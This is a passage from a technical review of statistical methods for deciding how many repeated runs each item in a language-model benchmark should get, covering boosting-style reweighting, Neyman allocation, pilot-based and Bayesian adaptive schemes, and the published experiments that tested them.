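With a floor of 20%, the probabilities after ten rounds are 7% for A, 10% for B and 83% for C. If the pilot had wrongly shown B to be stable, B would still get at least one draw in fifteen on average, and the error would soon show up in its answers. The floor protects items less on a large benchmark. With 500 items and 500 draws per round, a 20% floor provides 100 draws, so an item with almost no weight comes up about once every five rounds. A floor also keeps every item's probability above zero, which some methods of correcting the final score require.

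But a floor doesn't stop the underlying weights from drifting. In the long run, A and B each get 6.7% and C gets 86.7%, so the evaluator treats B the same as A, which never varies.

A cap limits the largest share instead. If no item may have more than 50% and the excess goes to the others in proportion to their weights, the shares after ten rounds are 7%, 43% and 50%. This prevents one item from taking everything, but if the rounds continue, B also reaches the cap and A gets nothing. With a cap of 1% on a benchmark of 500 items, the 100 most unstable items would eventually share all the runs equally and the other 400 would get none. The weights then act only as a cut-off, and small errors in estimating u determine which items get runs.

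Decay makes older rounds count for less. Before each update, the evaluator raises every weight to a power λ (lambda) below 1, which moves the weights back toward equality. This eventually balances the effect of multiplying by exp(ηu), and each item's weight settles in proportion to exp(ηu/(1 − λ)). With η = 1 and λ = 0.8, the exponent is 5u, so the weights settle at the values they would reach after five rounds without decay, which are 6%, 16% and 78%. With λ = 0.5, they settle at the values for two rounds. Decay would also let the weights adjust if the model changed during the evaluation, for example because a provider updated it. For a fixed model, the estimate of u should still use all the runs, since old ones are as informative as new ones.

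An additive update adds ηu to an item's weight each round instead of multiplying the weight. If every item starts with a weight of 1, the weights after ten rounds are 1, 2.8 and 6, which gives shares of 10%, 29% and 61%. As the rounds continue, each item's share approaches its u divided by the sum of u over all items, so an item that is twice as unstable gets twice the runs. For pass/fail scores, u is proportional to the within-item variance. Neyman allocation uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so it favours the most unstable items less strongly.

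| Update, with η = 1 | Shares of A, B and C after ten rounds | Shares in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| exp(ηu), undamped | 1%, 4%, 95% | 0%, 0%, 100% |
| With a 20% uniform floor | 7%, 10%, 83% | 7%, 7%, 87% |
| With a 50% cap | 7%, 43%, 50% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| With decay, λ = 0.8 | 8%, 18%, 74% | 6%, 16%, 78% |
| Additive | 10%, 29%, 61% | 0%, 26%, 74% |

These figures were calculated for three items with known instability, not measured in a real evaluation. They suggest that an evaluator who wants to keep the multiplicative form should use decay, so that the shares don't depend on when the evaluation stops, and add a uniform floor in case some instability didn't show up in the pilot. The additive update also needs a floor, because otherwise an item that looks stable in the pilot gets a shrinking share. Caps seem the least useful of the four.

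Boosting also tends to favour faulty items, and damping does not correct this. Freund and Schapire examined the handwritten digits with the most weight after 4, 12 and 25 rounds of training, and report that such examples are often mislabelled or hard to read. If there are many of them, the emphasis on hard examples can make AdaBoost's classifier worse. The variant Gentle AdaBoost puts less emphasis on hard examples, and another variant, BrownBoost, reduces the emphasis on examples that seem too hard to ever get right. An ambiguous benchmark item can stay unstable however often the evaluator runs it, so the evaluator should read the highest-weighted items before running them more.

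### Related methods that researchers have tested

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no evaluation method that uses the exponential update to choose which items to rerun, though one search is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers have tested the update for another purpose, as well as other ways of concentrating effort on unstable items.

*AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (Jin, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses the true AdaBoost update. Its weak classifiers are sets of text descriptions, such as "a photo of a beagle", which a model compares with an image to classify it. In each round, the method chooses descriptions that reduce the weighted error on a few labelled images, then raises the weights of the images it still gets wrong. The experiments used 50 rounds on most datasets. With one labelled image per class, average accuracy over eleven datasets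 was 63.8%, compared with 62.7% for the best earlier method that also used readable descriptions. With sixteen images per class, the gap was often wider. On a dataset of flower species, for example, the boosted descriptions reached 85.9% and the best earlier text method 75.5%, while a method that tunes numerical prompts instead of text reached 94.7%. Boosting the descriptions requires labels, and it requires choosing new descriptions in each round, which an evaluator who reruns a fixed model can't do.

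An older method can use disagreement instead of labels to choose questions. In *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aimed to improve a model's answers, not to measure them. They used a prompt containing a few solved problems, sampled ten answers to each question, and then built another prompt from the questions the model had found hard. After ten rounds, they took the most common answer to each question as the final one. One version used the correct answers to choose the new examples. The label-free version treated the model's most common answer as correct if at least 70% of its answers agreed, or 80% for multiple choice. From the questions that met this threshold, it took the 24 with the least agreement and picked eight at random for the next prompt. It relied on this ranking and used no weights or exponential update.

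The main experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model that has since been withdrawn, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The baseline sampled 100 answers from a single prompt and again took the most common one. The label-free version did better than this on four of the five datasets, scoring 83.3% against 81.0% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for example. It did worse on MMLU570, a sample of general-knowledge questions, scoring 68.1% against 70.2%. In the version that used correct answers, the researchers also tried weighting the prompts' votes with a formula adapted from AdaBoost, which made almost no difference.

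To save compute, the label-free version stopped running a question once its answers reached the agreement threshold. After ten rounds, only 280 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions were still running. The method answered 46% of these correctly, compared with 92% of the questions it had stopped running, so it had stopped on a wrong answer for about 80 questions.

This stopping rule is suited to finding the most likely answer, but not to measuring a pass rate. If 70% of a model's answers to a question are correct, the most common answer is clear. But the within-item variance is 0.21, close to its maximum of 0.25, so an evaluator estimating the mean should run this question more often.

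Pitis and colleagues also listed the questions with the least agreement on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. Some were ambiguous or contained spelling errors, and one consisted only of the numbers 81, 162, 49, 98, 25, 50 and 55. The most common answer to that question got about 26% of the responses, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random among the five options. An evaluator who reweighted items by instability would keep rerunning this question.

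Disagreement can also show which cases need more work from a model judge. In *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a judge picks the better of two responses to a question about an image, then judges the same pair with the order swapped. If both verdicts favour the same response, the method keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the judge follows a slower procedure in which it writes instructions for that case, gives a verdict, criticises its own work and revises a general set of guidelines for later cases.

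The researchers tested this selective method with GPT-4.1 on 1,247 cases from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from another benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, the share of cases that the judge got right in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8%, and the judge read and wrote 3.9 times as much text as it did when giving a single ordinary verdict per case. Applying the slower procedure to every case gave 64.6% and used 10.9 times as much text. Taking the majority of five ordinary verdicts on every case used 5 times as much text and gave only 53.7%. Repetition helps little here because a judge that tends to prefer whichever response comes first will show the same preference in most runs.

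When only one order of each pair counted, the full version was more accurate on VL-RewardBench, at 74.5% against 67.6%, but the selective version was more accurate on the other benchmark. The savings depend on how many cases are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on more than half of the cases, and the selective version cost 15.2 times as much as a single verdict.

Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that their signal can't detect cases in which the judge is consistent but wrong. On VL-RewardBench, GPT-4.1's ordinary verdicts agreed across the two orders in 80.1% of cases, with 52.9% right both times and 27.2% wrong both times. The method never sent the consistently wrong cases for more work, although they outnumbered the 19.9% it flagged.

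Another approach is to look for items on which a model passes about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, do this by writing new items instead of repeating old ones. Their search starts with a plain request and adds features that make it harder, such as a role-play setting or a limit on length. It runs the resulting item on the model, estimates the pass rate, and gives the item a reward of

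1 − 2|estimated pass rate − 0.5|.

Pass rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 give rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1, so the rewards rank the items in the same order as their score instabilities. The search then favours requests and features that have received high rewards. It uses Thompson sampling instead of multiplying weights, so it still tries options with few results, because their true value is uncertain. The search tends to add more features after an item that is too easy and fewer after one that is too hard.

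The researchers searched for about 50 such items for each of nine open models in each of four areas: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following precise instructions, and resisting pressure to agree with the user. They then ran the items 40 times on every model and fitted a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which the chance of passing depends on the difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. A perfect search would give each model an average predicted pass rate of 0.5 on its own items. The average was between 0.4 and 0.6 in 29 of the 36 combinations of model and area. The worst case was a small DeepSeek model, which averaged 0.83 on refusing harmful requests. The search also found harder items for stronger models, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.97 in the four areas.

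Individual items were less predictable than these averages. The typical gap between an item's predicted and observed pass rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.34 across models and areas, while chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.08 with 40 runs. Part of the gap comes from the Rasch formula, which assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for every model. Wang and colleagues also note that models write and grade many of the items, which can introduce systematic bias.

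Choosing items this way makes their plain average almost useless as a measure of how good a model is, because if the search succeeds, a weak model and a strong one both pass about half of their own items. The researchers therefore compare models by their estimated ability on the Rasch scale. Reweighting a fixed benchmark causes a milder form of the same problem, because a plain average over all runs gives unstable items more weight than the others.

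## Dividing a fixed budget after a pilot

The evaluator has to decide how many items to use before dividing a budget among them, and sometimes repeating any item is a mistake.

### More items or more runs per item

Suppose the evaluator can afford B runs and spreads them equally over N items drawn from a large pool, so that each item gets B/N runs. The earlier formula for the variance of the mean becomes

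(variance of p across items)/N + (average within-item variance)/B.

The second term depends only on the total budget, while the first falls as N grows. To estimate general ability, the evaluator should therefore run as many items as possible once each. Repeats become worthwhile when the items run out or when new ones are expensive. If writing an item costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per item is

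n = √(c × average within-item variance / variance of p across items).

In Miller's example, the within-item variance is twice the between-item variance, so if a new item costs as much as 50 runs, each item should get ten runs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compares three ways of dividing the same number of calls, using a pool of 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A repeating plan ran each question three times with one wording of the instructions. A single-run plan used the same wording but ran each question once, so it covered more questions. A pilot-guided plan used 30 questions to estimate how much each source of variation added to the error, then put its calls where they would reduce the error most. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of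 the mean, and the wording accounted for 2.7%. The pilot-guided plan therefore added questions first and tried other wordings only after it had used all 200.

The repeating plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the pilot-guided plan, depending on the budget. If the model's answers never varied, tripling the number of questions would cut the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions the repeating plan left out. The single-run plan stopped improving once it had used every question, and at larger budgets its error was about twice that of the pilot-guided plan.

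These models answered about 84% of the questions correctly, and most of their errors were probably the same in every run. Repeats would help more on a hard mathematics test, where pass rates are less extreme. The small share for wording also depends on Messing's decision to leave out a fifth wording, which failed to ask for a single letter and caused many responses to be cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

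For other systems, it may be better to use more of the calls on new wordings than on repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model judge that always chooses answer A under half of the wordings and answer B under the rest. Repeating a wording would waste calls because the judge would give the same answer each time.

Messing also warns about error bars that reflect only reruns of the same items. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard uses such error bars, and they separate 4 of its 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs. Adaptive resampling likewise produces a narrow interval that holds only for the items and setup tested.

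### Neyman allocation

For a fixed set of items, the evaluator needs run counts n that add up to B and make Σσ²/n as small as possible. Here σ is the standard deviation of an item's score, which is √(p(1 − p)) for pass/fail scores. One more run on an item that already has n runs reduces its term from σ²/n to σ²/(n + 1), a saving of

σ²/(n(n + 1)).

For large n this is close to (σ/n)². If the saving were larger on one item than on another, moving a run to the first would lower the total variance. At the best division, σ/n is therefore the same for every item, so each item's runs are proportional to its standard deviation:

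n = B × σ/Σσ.

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described for survey sampling in 1934, gives each item a number of runs proportional to its standard deviation. An item with a pass rate of 0.99 has about 1/25 of the variance of an item at 0.5, so its standard deviation is about a fifth as large and it gets about a fifth as many runs.

Substituting these run counts into the variance formula and dividing by the variance under uniform repetition gives

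(Σσ)²/(N Σσ²).

The ratio is 1 if every item has the same standard deviation, and it falls as the standard deviations become more unequal. For the benchmark with pass rates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the standard deviations are 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.8²/(3 × 0.34), or 0.63.

The table compares this with the boosting update's weights after ten rounds with η = 1. Each row divides all 30 runs into fixed shares, and the fractions are average numbers of runs.

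| Division of 30 runs | Item A | Item B | Item C | Variance relative to uniform | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform repetition | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 6.1 points |
| Neyman allocation | 0 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 0.63 | 4.9 points |
| Boosting weights | 0.2 | 1.2 | 28.6 | 2.5 | 9.8 points |
| Boosting weights with a 20% floor | 2.2 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 1.2 | 6.7 points |

Item C is the most unstable, but each extra run on it lowers the sum Σσ²/n by less than the one before. After 28 runs, one more lowers the sum by 0.0003, while a second run on item B would lower it by 0.045, nearly 150 times as much. The boosting weights keep assigning runs to C because they depend only on how unstable an item is, not on how many runs it has had. The benchmark mean weights both items equally, so an error in the estimate for B affects it as much as an equal error in the estimate for C.

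A few rounds of boosting would still help. With the weights from round three, the variance is 0.76 times its value under uniform allocation. It is about equal to the uniform value with the weights from round six, and more than 50 times as large with those from round twenty. Drawing some runs in every round limits this increase, because the early weights are more even. With the runs spread equally over ten rounds, the variance is about 0.89 times the uniform value, and over twenty rounds it is about 1.3 times.

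The additive update ends up dividing runs in proportion to the variance, which gives a ratio of 0.67. The evaluator could get the same result by dropping item A and splitting the runs equally between B and C. On any benchmark, dividing runs in proportion to the variance is no better than dividing them equally among the items that vary. Neyman's rule does better because it divides runs in proportion to the square root of the variance.

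### Why small pilots mislead

Neyman's formula needs standard deviations that the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator can estimate them from a pilot and put the estimates into the formula. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule.

With four pilot runs per item, the 30-run budget leaves 18 runs for later. There is a 66% chance that item B's pilot runs all agree, which makes its estimated standard deviation zero. In that case, if C's pilot runs were mixed and the evaluator guarantees every item one later run, A and B get one run each and C gets 16. The mean of the later runs then has 1.9 times the variance it would have with six runs per item.

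Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied this problem in experiments that divide people between a treatment group and a control group. The mathematics is the same for a benchmark of two items. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, the plug-in rule was less precise than an equal split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. A pilot of 50 narrowed this range to 0.81 to 1.23. For a strongly skewed distribution, the range was 0.49 to 2.22 with 20 people and 0.64 to 1.61 with 50.

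With two groups, Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance. The possible loss has no limit, because a misleading pilot can leave one group almost empty. In simulations where both groups had the same standard deviation and the pilot had 20 people, the plug-in rule raised the mean squared error by about 3% for normal outcomes, 17% for skewed ones and 26% for the distribution with the most extreme values.

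The rule does worst when most outcomes are ordinary but a few are extreme, which kurtosis measures. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. For a pass/fail score, kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, which is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5, 8 at 0.9 and 98 at 0.99. A small pilot therefore measures variance fairly well for items that pass about half the time, but often misjudges it for items that nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

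Benchmarks have more to gain from unequal allocation than most of the experiments that Cai and Rafi examined. In ten completed economics trials, the two groups mostly had similar standard deviations, while a benchmark item's standard deviation can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. But four pilot runs per item is far fewer than the 10 or 25 people per group in Cai and Rafi's examples.

One remedy they tested is to raise the estimated ratio of standard deviations to a power below 1, which moves the division toward an equal split. In their simulations, this seemed to work better than the two alternatives they tried. When the estimates are right, it increases the variance only slightly. In the three-item benchmark, applying a power of 0.5 to the true standard deviations gives a variance ratio of 0.64 instead of 0.63. But an estimate of zero stays zero, so this doesn't help item B after a unanimous pilot.

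In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) uses the uncertainty in the estimates to decide how far to move from an equal split. For two groups, his rule computes a confidence interval for each standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. Suppose one item passes all four pilot runs and another passes two. Exact 95% intervals for the pass rates put the first item's standard deviation between 0 and 0.5 and the second's between 0.25 and 0.5. The midpoints are 0.25 and 0.375, so the first item gets 40% of the later runs instead of none.

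Yamin compared the rules in simulations based on four field experiments, measuring each rule's loss as the increase in variance over ideal Neyman allocation. With a pilot of 30 people, the plug-in rule's average loss was infinite in six of nine cases, because it sometimes left a group empty. His own rule's loss never exceeded that of equal allocation by more than 0.09 percentage points. With a pilot of 500 people in an experiment with several treatments, his rule achieved 81% of the possible gain over equal allocation, compared with 77% for the plug-in rule.

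### Speculative Evaluation

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, developed a two-stage method for benchmarks with pass/fail scores. It works as follows:

1. Before the evaluation, choose the number of pilot runs per item, m, and the weight of the pilot in the final score. Both come from simulations that use only the number of items and the budget.
2. Run every item m times and count its passes, S.
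3. Use the counts from all items to estimate how pass rates are distributed over the benchmark.
4. Combine this distribution with each item's own count to calculate its expected within-item variance, v.
5. Assign one later run to every item. Then assign the remaining runs one at a time, each to the item with the largest value of v/(L(L + 1)), where L is the number of later runs it has so far.
6. Carry out the later runs and take the weighted average of the pilot mean and the later mean. Fixing the weight in advance keeps this average unbiased.

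The distribution in step 3 is a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It can describe pass rates that cluster around an average or pile up at both ends. Shen and colleagues describe it by its mean, ξ (xi), and a concentration, κ (kappa), which is small when pass rates pile up near 0 and 1. For given values of ξ and κ, the expected variance of an item is

v = (ξκ + S)((1 − ξ)κ + m − S) / ((κ + m)(κ + m + 1)).

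This in effect adds κ imaginary runs to every item, a share ξ of which are passes. The evaluator doesn't know ξ and κ, so the method starts with almost no assumptions about them and averages v over their possible values, weighting each pair by how well it fits the pilot data. The items share one distribution whose parameters are also estimated (a hierarchical model), so results on one item affect the estimates for the others.

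For example, let ξ = 0.5 and κ = 1, and suppose three items pass four, three and two of their four pilot runs. Their expected variances are 0.075, 0.175 and 0.208, so the item with four passes would get about 60% as many later runs as the item with two. If nearly all the other items gave the same result in every pilot run, κ might be 0.2 instead. The expected variance of the item with four passes would then fall to 0.019, and the 60% would fall to about 30%. The pilot results thus set the strength of the shrinkage described earlier.

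With κ = 1 and nine later runs to divide among these three items, each item first gets one run. The next six go, in order, to the items with two, three, four, two, three and two passes. In total, the item with four passes gets two runs, the item with three passes gets three, and the item with two passes gets four. This greedy procedure finds the best possible whole-number division because each additional run on an item saves less than the one before, so taking the largest available saving at every step gives the largest total saving.

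For a benchmark of 100 items, the pilot length selected in simulations was 4 runs per item out of a budget of 8 per item, 6 out of 16, 10 out of 32 and 16 out of 64. As the budget grows, the pilot gets longer, but its share of the budget falls from half to a quarter.

### How much variance the method removes

Shen and colleagues tested the method on six open Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 1,418 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects, divided into 18 groups of 19 to 100. They collected 1,024 responses to each problem from each model, about 8.7 million in total, and treated the observed pass rates as the true ones. In one of the 108 combinations of model and problem group, every pass rate was 0 or 1, so there was no variance to reduce. For each of the other 107, they simulated 8,192 pilots per budget and calculated the variance of the final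 score.

The table gives the average variance as a percentage of the variance under uniform repetition with the same number of runs.

| Average runs per item | True pass rates known | Speculative Evaluation | Separate Bayesian estimates | Raw pilot frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.7% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 80.1% | 81.9% | 92.6% |
| 32 | 39.5% | 73.0% | 74.2% | 91.9% |
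| 64 | 39.3% | 66.4% | 67.0% | 91.5% |

Speculative Evaluation reduced the variance by 12.8% at 8 runs per item and by 33.6% at 64, which makes the error bars about 7% and 19% narrower. An oracle using the true pass rates would have reduced the variance by about 60% at every budget, so even at 64 runs the method achieved only a little over half of the possible reduction. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, uniform repetition with 32 runs gave one 4-billion-parameter model a 95% interval of plus or minus 1.85 points. Speculative Evaluation would narrow it to about 1.70, and the oracle to about 1.49.

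The last two columns show simpler versions of the method. If all of an item's pilot runs agree, the version that uses raw pilot frequencies estimates the item's variance as zero, so the item normally gets only its one guaranteed later run. The researchers chose the best pilot length for this version after seeing the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage, but it still reduced variance by no more than 8.5%. With 100 items and a budget of 64 runs per item, its best pilot used 55 of the 64 runs, which left few to reallocate.

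The version with separate Bayesian estimates adds a small, equal number of imaginary passes and failures to every item, so results on one item don't affect the estimates for another. The researchers tuned that number on the test data too, and the results came within 2.4 percentage points of the full method at every budget. Most of the gain over raw frequencies therefore seems to come from not treating unanimous items as perfectly stable. The shared distribution is useful mainly because it removes the need for this tuning, which an evaluator couldn't do for a new benchmark.

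The method did worse than uniform repetition in only one of the 107 combinations, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a set of 100 mathematics problems. The method's variance was 2.4% higher at 16 runs per item and 0.4% higher at 32. The pass rate was below 0.2 or above 0.8 on 96 of the 100 problems. The oracle would have reduced the variance by about 23%, but the pilot was too short to rank the items by variance reliably.

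### The time cost of waiting for the pilot

Uniform repetition can send every request at once, but a two-stage method has to wait for the slowest pilot response before it can finish dividing the remaining runs, which leaves some of the hardware idle. On eight GPUs handling up to 256 requests at a time, this wait made Speculative Evaluation take 34% longer than uniform repetition at 8 runs per item and 11% longer at 64.

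To shorten the wait, Shen and colleagues added the speculative step that gives the method its name. The software updates a provisional division as pilot results arrive and starts some later runs early. When the pilot ends, it keeps the runs included in the final division, cancels or discards the others, and adds any that are missing. The software numbers each run in advance, so a response that finishes quickly can't take the place of a slower one. Without this rule, short responses would be overrepresented, and they might be right more or less often than long ones.

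The speculative version still took longer than uniform repetition with the same number of runs. However, to be equally precise, uniform repetition would need on average about 21 runs per item instead of 16, and about 107 instead of 64. The researchers rounded these numbers down for each combination, which slightly favoured uniform repetition, and measured how long the extra runs took.

| Average runs per item | Extra time for Speculative Evaluation | Extra time for uniform repetition with similar precision |
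|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| 16 | 2.9% | 13.6% |
| 32 | 5.5% | 28.0% |
| 64 | 6.6% | 42.8% |

The method saved time only with 16 or more runs per item. With 8, the gain in precision was small and there were too few later runs to keep the hardware busy while the pilot finished. The minimum number of runs needed to save time would be different on other hardware. Each setting was timed only once, and the times exclude scoring, which can be slow for code or for responses that need a model judge. The pilot results were simulated from the known pass rates, so the test didn't capture any link between how long a response takes and whether it is correct.

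### Sampling from the uncertainty instead

If a pilot is misleading, reallocating the budget only once afterwards leaves no chance to correct the error. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this by allocating the budget one observation at a time. The method estimates an average over groups of examples, such as texts on which a classifier is more or less confident. Each observation is a label for a new example rather than a repeated run, but the variance formula has the same form, with groups in place of items.

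After a small pilot, the method keeps a probability distribution for each group's variance. At each step it draws one variance at random from each distribution, calculates how much another observation in each group would reduce the variance of the overall estimate if the drawn values were correct, and samples the group with the largest reduction. This is a form of Thompson sampling. A group with few observations has a wide distribution, so the method will sometimes draw a high variance for it and sample it again, even if its pilot results were all the same. As observations accumulate, the distributions narrow and each group's share of the observations approaches its share under Neyman allocation. If some observations cost more than others, the evaluator divides each reduction by the cost of the observation.

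Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with five groups, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%, and total budgets of 100 to 2,000 observations. Its mean squared error was at most 14% higher than an oracle's that knew the variances, while equal allocation's was 36% to 49% higher. A plug-in rule that always sampled the group with the largest estimated reduction in error had between 5 and 79 times the oracle's error. If a group shows no errors in the pilot, this rule may never sample it again, so the uncertainty about that group remains however large the budget is.

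The researchers found the same pattern with a classifier of online comments. With 2,000 labels, the oracle assigned 703 to the group on which the classifier was least confident, and TS-Neyman assigned 695. The plug-in rule assigned 1,506, leaving too few for the other groups. On simulated continuous scores, however, a slightly larger pilot brought the plug-in rule's error close to the oracle's. With two pilot observations per group, its error was 1.7 or 3.0 times the oracle's, depending on the distribution, but with five it was within 2% of the oracle's. Continuous scores in a pilot are almost never all identical, so the estimated variance is rarely zero. Evaluators may therefore need a Bayesian method less for finely graded scores than for pass/fail scores.

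Morikawa and colleagues warn that a method aimed at one overall average can neglect small or stable groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend a minimum number of observations per group, which serves the same purpose as a uniform floor.

Shen and colleagues adapted TS-Neyman to repeated runs on individual items and tested it on their 107 combinations, tuning it on the test data. Its average error was 88.6% of the uniform value at 8 runs per item and 67.2% at 64, close to Speculative Evaluation's 87.2% and 66.4%. This comparison counts runs but not waiting time. TS-Neyman needs the score of each run before choosing the next item, so in its original form it can't send many requests in parallel.

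## Choosing the next item run by run, and deciding when to stop

TS-Neyman chooses each observation to make an average more precise. The same approach works for other target quantities if the evaluator can calculate how much another run on each item would probably help. The evaluator can also use this calculation to stop when further runs are no longer useful, so the budget doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

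### Items as the arms of a bandit

Statisticians call this kind of choice a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next. In an evaluation, each item is an arm and each run is a pull. The reward is how much the run reduces the evaluator's uncertainty about the target quantity.

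A failed run can be as informative as a pass, so the evaluator, unlike a gambler, doesn't need a run to succeed. The reward from an item also tends to shrink as its runs accumulate, so a rule that always picks the item with the largest expected reward will move on to other items after a while, unlike the boosting-style update.

### Counting the items that a model passes reliably

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this framing to estimate how many items have a pass rate above a threshold. This count can differ sharply from the number of items passed in a single run. In one test, GPT-5.4 nano correctly answered 17 of 27 questions in a single run on GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6.

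The method represents what the evaluator knows about each item's pass rate as a Beta distribution. A distribution that starts as Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + r, β + n − r) after r passes in n runs. Each item has its own distribution, so unlike in Speculative Evaluation, results on one item don't affect the others.

Let g be the probability, according to this distribution, that an item's pass rate is above the threshold. The evaluator is nearly certain about the item when g is close to 0 or 1, and least certain when g is 0.5. Because the items are independent,

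variance of the count = Σ g(1 − g).

To choose the next run, the method does the following:

1. For each item, calculate what g(1 − g) would be after another pass and after another failure.
2. Average the two values, weighting each by how likely that result is.
3. Subtract the average from the current g(1 − g) to get the expected drop in variance.
4. Run the item with the largest expected drop, update its Beta distribution, and start again.

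For example, suppose the threshold is 0.85 and an item has passed all four of its runs. This example starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all pass rates as equally likely, because the arithmetic is easier than with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) that Kher and colleagues used in their tests. After four passes the distribution is Beta(5, 1). The probability that the pass rate is 0.85 or lower is 0.85⁵, or 0.444, so g is 0.556 and the item adds 0.247 to the variance of the count.

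A fifth pass would raise g to 1 − 0.85⁶, or 0.623, and the item would add 0.235. A failure would lower g to 0.224, and the item would add 0.174. The estimated probability of a pass is 5/6, the mean of Beta(5, 1). After one more run, the item would therefore add 5/6 × 0.235 + 1/6 × 0.174 = 0.225 on average, 0.022 less than it adds now.

The table gives the same calculation for items with fewer passes. The last column shows the expected within-item variance, which matters if the target is the benchmark mean.

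| Result of four runs | Probability that the pass rate exceeds 0.85 | Expected drop in the variance of the count | Expected within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passes | 56% | 0.0221 | 0.119 |
| 3 passes | 16% | 0.0069 | 0.190 |
| 2 passes | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.214 |

An evaluator estimating the mean would run the item with two passes next, because its score probably varies most. For estimating the count, a run on the item with four passes is about 50 times as useful. The item with two passes has already failed twice in four runs, so its pass rate is very unlikely to be above 0.85, and another result would hardly change that. The expected drop in variance equals the expected squared change in g, so the method favours items whose next result could change the evaluator's conclusion, usually those close to the threshold. If the threshold were 0.5, the item with two passes would come first.

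This version of the method is called greedy because it always picks the item with the largest expected drop. Kher and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, which replaces the 5/6 in the example with a pass rate drawn at random from the item's Beta distribution, but greedy selection did slightly better. Unlike the plug-in rule that did badly in the TS-Neyman experiments, greedy selection never treats an item's pass rate as certain after a few identical results, because a Beta distribution always leaves some uncertainty. In the example, four passes out of four still leave a 44% chance that the pass rate is no higher than 0.85, so the method keeps running the item.

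### How many runs the method saved

Kher and colleagues simulated 1,000 evaluations per benchmark by drawing from responses they had collected in advance. Besides GAIA, they used 15 tasks from ALFWorld, in which an agent does household chores in a text-based simulation, and 80 prompts from MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, a judge model compared answers from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and a "pass" meant that the judge preferred GPT-4o mini. The threshold was 0.75 on MT-Bench and 0.9 on the other two benchmarks.

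Greedy selection needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than uniform repetition to estimate the count equally accurately on GAIA and ALFWorld, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. On GAIA, greedy selection reduced the average error to half an item after about 8 runs per question, while uniform repetition needed about 14.

Across thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, the savings ranged from 40% to 67% on GAIA and from 20% to 53% on ALFWorld. On MT-Bench they ranged from 30% to 74% at five thresholds, but at the other two, 0.6 and 0.9, greedy selection never settled at the accuracy that uniform repetition reached with the full budget. On JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, the method saved nothing at the main threshold of 0.95 because the model refused nearly every request almost every time.

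"Accuracy" in these comparisons means closeness to the estimate from all the stored responses, of which GAIA and ALFWorld had only 20 per item. By this measure, greedy selection's error after an average of ten runs per item was about a third of uniform repetition's. Kher and colleagues also compared both methods with a simple count of the items whose observed pass rate was above the threshold. Measured against that count, greedy selection's error was only 10% lower than uniform repetition's on GAIA and 2% lower on ALFWorld. The count is itself noisy, because a borderline item can fall on either side of the threshold by chance in 20 runs. The agentic results therefore show that greedy selection reaches the answer of a 20-run evaluation sooner, but they give little evidence of how close that answer is to the truth. On MT-Bench, which had 100 responses per prompt, greedy selection's error was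 nearly 30% lower by either measure.

The method can also compare two models. For each item, the evaluator adds the two models' expected drops, then runs both on the item with the largest sum. Kher and colleagues simulated a benchmark of 50 items on which one model was clearly better on ten items and equal on the rest. With 25 runs per model, this rule identified the better model in 84% of simulations, compared with about 73% for uniform repetition. Choosing items separately for each model raised the figure to 92%, but the two models then usually had different numbers of runs on the same items, so part of the measured difference could come from how the runs were allocated.

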